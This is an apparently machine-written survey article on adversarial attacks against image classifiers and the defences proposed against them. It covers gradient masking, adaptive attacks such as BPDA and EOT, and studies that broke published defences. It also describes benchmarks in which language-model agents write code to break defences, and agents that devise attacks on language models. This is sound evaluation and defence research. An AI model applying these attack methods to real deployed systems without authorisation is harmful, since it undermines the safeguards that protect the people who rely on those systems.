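# Randomised models, regularisation and robust features as defences against adversarial attack

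## Adversarial examples and how resistance to them is measured

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph by shifting each pixel value by .007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person. An altered image that fools one model will often fool others, including models with a different design or different training data, so the weakness is not specific to a single network.

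The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies such attacks as "evasion", in which the attacker changes only the inputs to a model that has finished training. In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the attacker tampers with the training stage. NIST's examples of evasion include stop signs misclassified as speed limit signs and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the opposite lane.

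Researchers have proposed many defences, and attackers have broken a large share of them. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the literature at more than 3,000 papers and wrote that it was often unclear which defences made models more robust and which only made the usual attacks fail. NIST adds that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, so the case for most defences rests on experiments. A robustness figure therefore means little unless readers know what the attacker could do and how hard the evaluators tried to break the defence.

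### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

An attacker adds a change δ to an image x, which is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 with correct label y. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier's top label for it is not y and δ stays within a set limit. That limit is nearly always a bound on a norm of δ, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget.

Most of the literature uses one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the δᵢ². Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, hence 3,072 numbers. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every number by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move one number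 through half its range and leave the rest alone, or spread the change evenly, moving each number by only about 2.3 steps. Each budget therefore allows some changes that the other forbids.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues run, uses these two values for CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The budget is meant to be small enough that no permitted change alters an image's true label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey. Small budgets, however, exclude rotations, colour shifts and many other changes that a real attacker might try. Croce and colleagues treat robustness within a small norm ball as necessary but not sufficient.

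The budget is one part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and may query. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, weights and training data. NIST includes adaptive attacks in this category, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send queries and read the outputs. An attacker without access to the model can also use a transfer attack, which means building adversarial examples on a substitute model in the hope that they also fool the target. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

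Testing a randomised defence also requires a convention for what the attacker knows about its randomness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that a white-box attacker knows the distribution from which the defence draws its random numbers, but not the draw itself. This seems fair, because an attacker who could foresee the draw would face a deterministic model, while if the attacker did not know the distribution, the defence would be relying on secrecy.

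Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with no attack. Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the attack budget permits. In practice, the term nearly always means the share that it still classifies correctly under some stated attack. Most of the problems in this field come from the difference between these two definitions of robust accuracy.

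### Why tolerance of noise is not resistance to attack

A very simple classifier shows how tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose it multiplies each of an image's 3,072 numbers by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. An image with a total of 0.5 is classified as "cat".

The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031. The best plan is to lower every number that has a positive weight and raise every number that has a negative one, each by the full amount. One such change shifts the score by only 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.0003. But all 3,072 shifts point the same way, and together they come to about 0.96. The score drops from 0.5 to −0.46 and the answer flips to "dog". For any linear score with weights w, the worst shift is

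$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} |w^\top \delta| = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1 ,$$

and here the sum of the absolute weights, the ℓ1 norm, is 30.72.

If each number instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the shifts cancel. The typical total is then only √3,072 ≈ 55 times a single shift, instead of 3,072 times, which gives about 0.017. To change this image's classification, the noise would have to land some 29 standard deviations from its average. A tester could try a million noisy copies, see the right answer each time, and report perfect tolerance of noise at 8/255, even though an attacker could change the answer with shifts little more than half that size. The gap is wider for larger images, because the worst-case total grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the typical random total grows only with its square root. With four times as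 many inputs and weights of the same size, the worst-case total would be 3.9 and the typical random total 0.035.

Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument and supported it with measurements. A logistic regression model, which is linear in this sense, had an error rate of 1.6% when telling handwritten 3s from 7s, and 99% under the worst change at ε = 0.25. They also tested training with noise as a defence. A small neural network without any defence misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images of handwritten digits. The rate was 86.2% after training on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and 90.4% after training with uniform noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

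The linear explanation of adversarial examples may not fully apply to deep networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described it as the generally accepted explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that its underlying assumption, that a network behaves as one linear function near an input, was false. The adversarial image lay many linear pieces away from the original, and the attack directions crossed more pieces than random directions did. The linear approximation could still be useful, because many pieces could have similar slopes. The arithmetic about noise needs only the weaker premise that an attacker can make many small effects add up when they would cancel out under random noise.

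### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The weights of a linear score directly determine the worst-case change to the input, but for a deep network the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss is what training tries to minimise, and its gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value increases it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of the maximum allowed size, to x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). This finds the exact worst case for a linear model, but can miss it for a deep network because the gradient changes along the way.

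Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. In its ℓ∞ form:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Put back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range of valid pixel values. This is the projection.
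5. Go back to the second step, a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and θ for the model's weights,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Despite its name, projected gradient descent increases the loss when used as an attack. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 brightness levels each to train on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, enough to move a pixel value almost from one end of its permitted range to the other.

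Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. At each training step, PGD generates adversarial versions of the current batch against the current model, and the optimiser updates the weights as if those were the training images. The linear classifier needs no search, because the inner maximum reduces its margin by ε‖w‖₁. On a deep network, PGD finds only an approximate maximum.

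Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the approximation is good. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. The strength of the attack used in training matters a good deal. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle those examples but had no robustness against PGD.

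Their main CIFAR-10 model, at a budget of 8 levels, gave the following results.

| Attack on the same adversarially trained model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| Transfer of PGD examples from a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| Transfer of PGD examples from an independent copy with adversarial training | 64.2% |
| White-box FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
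| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Under the same perturbation budget, the model's accuracy ranges from 86% to 46% depending on the attacker. Ordinary training gave the same architecture 95.2% clean accuracy, about eight points more than adversarial training did. Adversarial training is also several times slower because each update needs seven extra gradient computations. Small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting a single class for every input.

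Researchers compare every later defence with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues because it has held up under testing. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that were presented at a leading 2018 conference and claimed white-box robustness. Adversarial training was one of the two that did not depend on unusable gradients. Croce and colleagues found that the best entries on their leaderboard were variants of it, with extra data and other refinements.

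### AutoAttack, and why an attack gives only an upper bound

A poorly chosen step size weakens PGD. The usual loss, cross-entropy, can also make the attack fail, because its gradient rounds to zero when a model is extremely confident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, divided the output scores of one such model by a constant. This changed none of the model's decisions, yet PGD began to work. When a defence's gradients mislead an attack although adversarial examples still exist, the failure is called gradient masking.

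Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that does not change when somebody rescales the scores, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients and gets 5,000 queries.

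An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using varied attacks helps because one can succeed where another fails. On one CIFAR-10 model, the first attack left 89.48% accuracy and the second left 0.00%. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. Adversarial training held up fairly well. The robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

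Testing a model by attacking it can only overestimate its robustness. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may have missed adversarial examples that exist. The share of images the model still classifies correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. Computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so nobody expects to have it for models of useful size. For example, one model on RobustBench had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, had done much better than the gradient attacks. This is a warning sign, because an attacker with more knowledge should not do worse. When they restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of once, accuracy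 fell to 7.4%.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. Designers can tune their defences to any fixed test, deliberately or not, so RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks. RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, models that run an optimisation loop at prediction time, and models with random components, because no standard test was reliable for them. A random model may also give different answers to the same input on different runs, which makes the definition of an adversarial example less clear. AutoAttack has a variant for random models that averages each gradient over 20 draws and reports the mean of five runs, but Croce and colleagues warn that such averaging is not always enough.

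*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects to the benchmark as a whole. It argues that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are so easy to detect that they would rarely succeed in practice, and that results on low-resolution images do not carry over to larger ones. The second point is a good reason for care with CIFAR-10 numbers. The first seems weaker, since a detector is another defence that an informed attacker can try to evade. The benchmark has stayed in use, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls it important. That paper's own tests use weaker attacks because AutoAttack pushes nearly all models without adversarial robustness below 10% accuracy, so it cannot be used to compare them.

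Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. A certified radius is a distance from an input within which the model's prediction has been proved not to change, either with certainty or with a stated level of confidence. Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. No attack within the budget can push robust accuracy below this figure. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein tested a model with a verified lower bound of 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. The model's true robust accuracy lies within that 0.64-point gap, so the 96.38% originally reported was too high. The two bounds are rarely this close. Certified accuracy is often far below accuracy under attack, especially for models that weren't trained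 to be certified, and a low certified figure may reflect a loose proof or a fragile model.

### What the three families of defence change

The linear classifier also shows where each family of defence intervenes. Randomised models change the prediction procedure. For each prediction, the system adds noise to the input or draws its weights, or a whole model, at random, so the attacker must find a change that works across many draws, not just against one known set of weights. Regularisation changes the training objective but not the prediction procedure, adding a term or constraint that penalises sensitivity. For the linear score, this means keeping ‖w‖₁ small, which limits the worst shift. Work on robust features tries to move the model's weight away from the thousands of faint patterns that an attacker can flip together and on to patterns that still predict the label after the worst change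 within the budget. The boundaries are loose, since adversarial training also changes the objective and, through it, the features.

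## How defences hide gradients and how adaptive attacks recover them

Gradient masking explains a large share of the robustness claims that later failed. A defence that masks its gradient stops attacks that follow that gradient, but an attacker who finds adversarial examples another way will still succeed.

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, is a well-known early case. A classifier turns its scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, which can include a divisor T, the temperature:

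$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

Defensive distillation trains one network at a high temperature, uses its probabilities as the labels for training a second network at the same temperature, and then runs the second network at T = 1. The aim was a smoother model that would react less to small changes in the input. But a network trained at T = 100, for example, has to spread its scores a hundred times further apart than at T = 1 to produce the same confidence, and the scores stay that far apart when T drops to 1.

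Suppose the top score is 0 and the other nine are −200. Each wrong class then has a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer stores the probability as zero, so the gradient of the loss is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found scores of about this size in a later defence, which reminded them of distillation. Dividing the scores by a constant, as Croce and Hein did, restores the gradient. In this example, dividing by 100 gives each wrong class a probability of about 6%.

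Carlini and Wagner broke distillation in this way in 2016. The later defence picks the class whose fixed centre lies nearest to the network's output. The same trick lowered its accuracy only from 24% to 18%, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to below 0.5% with a loss that pushed the output straight towards the centre of a wrong class.

### Shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients

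Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" when a defence's design makes the gradient unusable however the network is trained, whether or not the designers intended it. They distinguish this from the misleading gradients a network can learn during training. They found three forms of obfuscated gradients.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong. The simplest cause is rounding, because a function that rounds its input has zero slope almost everywhere and no defined slope at the jumps. Numerical instability can also shatter the gradient of a function that is mathematically smooth.

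Defences that make random choices at prediction time produce stochastic gradients. The gradient for one random draw applies to a version of the model that the attacker will probably never face again. Attackers usually respond with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws before each step.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence repeatedly feeds a network's output back in as its next input. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by one factor per pass. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to nearly 14,000, neither of which is much use for choosing a step. Defences that clean an image with a generative model before classifying it often have this structure. Athalye and colleagues avoid differentiating through the loop by changing the variable the attacker searches over. If the defence g moves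 every image onto some set of "clean" images, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function that only produces members of that set. Then g(h(z)) = h(z), so the defence doesn't change the attacker's image and the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Many defences with shattered gradients put a preprocessing step g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). The step might save the image as a JPEG or reduce the number of brightness levels to try to remove the perturbation. No useful gradient passes back through g to the pixels.

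However, g has to leave the image looking much the same, or f could not classify it. If g(x) ≈ x, then the slope of g should be close to the slope of the identity function, which is 1. So the attacker runs the image through the real preprocessor, takes the gradient of the classifier at the point where the image comes out, and applies it to the original pixels:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})} .$$

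Athalye and colleagues call the general method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For any layer without a usable gradient, the attacker finds a smooth function that behaves similarly. The attack uses the real layer in the forward pass, which computes the prediction, and the smooth function in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Using the smooth function in both passes made the attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. Because its gradients are slightly inaccurate, BPDA usually needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

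Thermometer encoding is an example of applying the method to a function less like the identity. It is intended to break linearity at the input, because Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. The encoding replaces each pixel value with l binary digits, the k-th of which is 1 if the value exceeds k/l. With ten digits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, but raising it to 0.71 changes the seventh digit to 1.

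The designers knew that ordinary gradient steps would fail on the binary digits, so they wrote their own attack. Against it, a CIFAR-10 model with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and 80% when adversarial training was added. The 80% would have been a large improvement on adversarial training alone, which gives a little under 50%.

For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit with

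$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\left(\max\left(x - k/l,\, 0\right),\, 1\right),$$

which is zero up to the threshold and then rises with slope 1. For a pixel at 0.66, the attack adds up the gradients of the six digits that are on and ignores the other four. This crude rule was enough. The model without adversarial training fell to 0%, and to 1% at half the budget. The model with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, well below what the same training achieves without the encoding. The inner attack during its training had been the designers' weak one, so the model had never met anything stronger.

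### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues chose their nine defences by taking every paper accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. This excluded two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They attacked each defence within the threat model of its own paper, because exceeding the stated perturbation limit would not test the paper's claim. On ImageNet, they set the harder task of making the model output a specific wrong class, chosen at random, because confusing two breeds of dog hardly counts as a failure.

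| Defence | Gradient problem | Test images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations such as JPEG compression | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Detector using local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
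| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven as fully circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly circumvented. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) slightly overstates this result by describing all seven as circumvented, since the attack on Defense-GAN succeeded only 45% of the time. Athalye and colleagues argue that the principle behind Defense-GAN offers no protection and that only imperfections in its cleaning step hindered their attack, but those imperfections remain an obstacle until someone removes them. The detector is also an unusual case, because its designers had said that they did not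 intend it as a defence. It missed high-confidence adversarial examples generated without taking it into account.

For defences meant to be combined with adversarial training, the table gives results for the defence alone. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

Both forms of adversarial training kept their claimed robustness. For the cascade version, which trains a second network partly on adversarial examples made against a first, the claimed figure was only 16% at a budget of 0.015, where standard adversarial training reaches more than 70%. The more important result is that the same attackers, using the same tools, could not push the standard version, from Mądry and colleagues, below its published figure. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still calls it empirically robust in 2026, but adds that it scales poorly to large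 models, gives little protection outside the threat model used in training, and reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

### Warning signs, and what a clean checklist is worth

Masking often shows in a defence's own published results. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of it. In each, an attacker with more power does no better than one with less, or does worse, which can only happen if the stronger attack is failing to use its extra power.

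- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. Many small steps should find at least as much as one large step. If they don't, the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, as Square Attack did on the RobustBench model that fell to 7.4%. Thermometer encoding showed the same sign before anyone broke it: adversarial examples transferred from another model cut its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left 80%.
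- An attack without a limit on distortion fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could simply swap in a picture of something else.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. If 100,000 random points turn up an error, a working gradient attack should have found one long before.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does, and more.

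People can see one of these signs and still draw the wrong conclusion. A 2019 paper on a defence built from error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. That budget is enough to turn every image grey, so no model can be right more than about one time in ten. Yet the paper cited the same curve as evidence against masking, because accuracy fell steeply as the budget grew. Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code, which squashed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, and then took another logarithm to compute the loss. These operations are harmless in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic they ruined the gradient. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the superfluous operations and used a better-behaved loss, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from a claimed 57% to below 20%. Repeated attacks aimed at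 each wrong class brought it under 5%.

Tramèr and colleagues also note that an attack tailored to a defence should do much better than one that ignores it, so similar results suggest that the tailoring was poor. They doubted one detector's results because two versions of PGD, which usually differ by a few percentage points, succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. The designers' PGD did not take the sign of the gradient, so it hardly changed the input when the model was confident and the gradient was tiny.

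Each of the five signs is good evidence that an attack has failed, but the absence of all five is much weaker evidence that it has worked. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, yet designers of randomised defences began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presented parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds noise to a network's weights or internal signals and adjusts the amount of noise during training. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

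Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 100 ImageNet classes with adversarial training at a budget of 4/255. Under ten steps of PGD, it kept 50.9% accuracy without the noise and 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 random draws, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust. They tried sixteen combinations of network, noise placement and budget, and in every one, accuracy under the averaged attack was lower than for the same network without noise.

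Popovic and colleagues relied on the clean checklist results in the designers' paper and did not repeat the checks, so their experiment does not show that a careful tester would have found nothing. It does show how the checklist can fail in practice. A poor gradient attack can still beat a one-step attack and a weak black-box attack, and it can still improve with a larger budget. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist, but they expect that to miss some masking too.

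### Thirteen defences, and then nine more

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. Yet when they attacked thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, they brought every one well below its claimed robustness. They needed hardly any new techniques, and they thought the remaining problem was how people tested defences.

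One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, was designed to hide its gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs (a tenth of them in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the prediction jumps. PGD uses the gradient at a single point, which gives no information about what lies beyond the next jump. Combined with adversarial training, the defence reportedly achieved 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image before each step, which largely cancelled the jumps and revealed the overall slope. After 100 such steps the accuracy was 0.16%, which means the defence had removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training normally gives.

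Other defences failed when attacks ran for longer. One defence trained several networks to disagree with each other. Its claimed accuracy under attack was 48.4% at a small budget of 0.01, measured with ten attack steps. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%, using 250 steps cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per image cut it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

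One defence that Tramèr and colleagues did not expect to fail used adversarial training to build a detector for each class, and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class gave it a low score. The design was simple and nothing suggested that it masked gradients. But the designers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors together. An attacker has to fool only one, so this wasted much of the perturbation budget. Aiming at one wrong class at a time reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, and from 55% to 37% in a second version that used the detectors themselves as the classifier. The gradients were fine but the attack had the wrong objective, so looking only for masked gradients is not enough.

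Not every one of the thirteen defences fell to zero accuracy under attack, and Tramèr and colleagues do not claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. They sent their findings to all thirteen design teams, and the twelve that replied accepted the results.

Later defences adapted at test time, running an optimisation on each incoming image to change the image or the model before the model makes a prediction. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined a representative group of these defences, nine by a later count. None was clearly better than a fixed model, and some weakened the fixed model they were built on while using more computation for every prediction. Croce, Gowal and colleagues still consider the approach promising and published a checklist for testing it. Given the experience with the earlier checklist,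 designers would be wise to treat the new one as a minimum.

### Can the attacking be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues thought no automated tool could ever test every defence. AutoAttack was run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and on two of these it succeeded only partly, while their hand-made attacks succeeded completely.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that algorithms such as PGD, which need little compute, have always beaten image defences far more reliably than people could by hand. A person decides what to optimise and writes the code, and the computer runs the search. That left people to read the defence and work out how to get a usable gradient from it, which language models can now attempt too.

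*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability. An agent, meaning a language model that can write and run code, gets the source code of a published defence and 1,000 images, which it must alter within the usual budget. The attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to below half of its clean accuracy. The benchmark has 51 implementations of real defences, and 24 more that a Google self-study course had rewritten to be easy to read.

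General-purpose coding agents broke none of the real defences. An agent that followed the steps a human attacker would take did better. The preprint reports that, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this agent could run 31 of the 51 defences properly, get some gradient from 22, make a one-step attack work on 13, and complete a full PGD attack on 11. In one case the model handled a non-differentiable step by inventing a gradient that added up the pixel values. When a gradient existed but gave the attack no useful direction, the agent never found the remedy, BPDA, even though it had been published seven years earlier. Old software was also an obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

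In the version published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report higher figures. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and several agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the tidied-up ones. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not reflect what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) shows some progress in a neighbouring area, where agents devised new attack algorithms against language models that outperformed the best existing ones.

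Other tools try to detect masking automatically. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents an open-source framework with more than 50 attacks and a screening step that runs before the computationally heavy ones. The screening checks whether an attack has stopped at a point from which the loss cannot rise any further within the budget. According to the abstract, masking was present in 92% of flagged cases. This measures how often a flag is correct, but not how many masked models go unflagged, which is what a user would most want to know. The figure also comes from CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, which already excludes random models and models with zero gradients, so some of the hardest cases were missing. The work is a single-author preprint that nobody seems to have checked independently.

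Talluri's literature review reports that Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. The good record of adversarial training therefore does not automatically extend to every variant.

### Do these studies pick on weak defences?

Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Their literature search found 1,652 papers that seemed to be about defending against adversarial examples. By those counts, attackers have publicly broken perhaps one defence in fifty, and a sceptic could say they chose defences that were easy to break.

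Published attacks don't cover a random sample of defences. A team that fails to break a defence has little to publish. Carlini and colleagues also point out that researchers get little credit for breaking a single defence, so attack papers tend to collect several that share a flaw. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences they studied in 2020 to illustrate different ideas, and passed over defences they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list. Their success against all thirteen is therefore not an estimate of how often defences fail in general.

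These studies don't seem to have chosen weak defences, though. All thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues examined had passed peer review at leading conferences. They fixed their list in advance and reported on everything in it, including one defence they picked as likely to be strong and another they expected to survive. The 2018 study had even less choice, because it took every paper from one conference that met its criteria, and seven out of nine is a bad result for papers that had already passed review. That study left out defences with proofs, so its tally doesn't apply to them.

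*AutoAdvExBench* comes closest to an unselected group, though it could include only defences whose code still ran, which left 46 of 211 suitable papers. Its agents failed to break 63% of the defences, but that figure is weak evidence of robustness. In the preprint, the best single agent could not get 20 of the 51 defences to run correctly, and such failures are not evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues also caution that they may have set up some defences badly, so a success on the benchmark does not prove that a defence is broken.

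Perhaps the best answer to the objection is that adversarial training survived the same attacks. The attackers reported in 2018 that their methods had failed against it, so a good defence can pass their tests. When only its designers have tested a new defence, it is sensible to assume at first that the published figure is too high, possibly by a great deal.

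## Random noise in inputs, activations and weights

With a randomised defence, an attacker prepares a perturbation against one version of the model but has to use it against another. Designers have put random noise in the image, the activations (the values one layer of a network passes to the next) and the weights.

### What each defence draws

Xie and colleagues proposed randomly resizing and padding the input image in 2018. The system scales a 299 × 299 pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. There are 12,528 possible resizing and padding patterns, and the system draws a new one for every prediction. The designers' strongest attack targeted a small fixed set of these patterns. Under this attack, the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had classified correctly before.

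In the same year, Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets some activations in each layer to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest to compensate. The researchers reported better accuracy against a single-step gradient attack.

In 2018, Liu, Cheng and colleagues described random self-ensemble, which adds normally distributed noise before each convolutional layer during both training and prediction, and averages the outputs of several noisy passes. On CIFAR-10 they reported 86% accuracy under an attack that left the best earlier defence with 48%. They set the amount of noise by hand. In 2019, He, Rakin and Fan proposed parametric noise injection, which adds noise to the weights or activations and adjusts the amount during training. They combined it with adversarial training and reported accuracy under PGD 6.8 points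 higher than with adversarial training alone.

A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each weight, with a mean and a spread, and draws a complete set of weights for each prediction. In 2019 Liu, Li and colleagues trained such a network on adversarial examples and reported a gain of 14 points over adversarial training and random self-ensemble, under PGD at a budget of 0.035. In *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (2023), Ma, Dong and Xu also train the noise in the weights but keep it between two bounds. Too little noise gives any two draws nearly the same gradient, so a perturbation made for one works on the other, while too much reduces clean accuracy. They reported a gain of 22 to 25 points over their baseline under AutoAttack.

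Each of these figures comes from the designers' own tests, and each depends on how the attack dealt with the random draws.

### Averaging over the draws

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with them by changing the attacker's goal. Let t stand for one random draw and f(t(x)) for the model's output under that draw. The attacker cannot know which t will come up, so the sensible aim is to raise the loss on average over all of them. If there are K equally likely draws, the average loss is

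$$J(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} L\big(f(t_i(x)), y\big).$$

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. The same holds for continuous noise under mild conditions:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L\big(f(t_j(x)), y\big).$$

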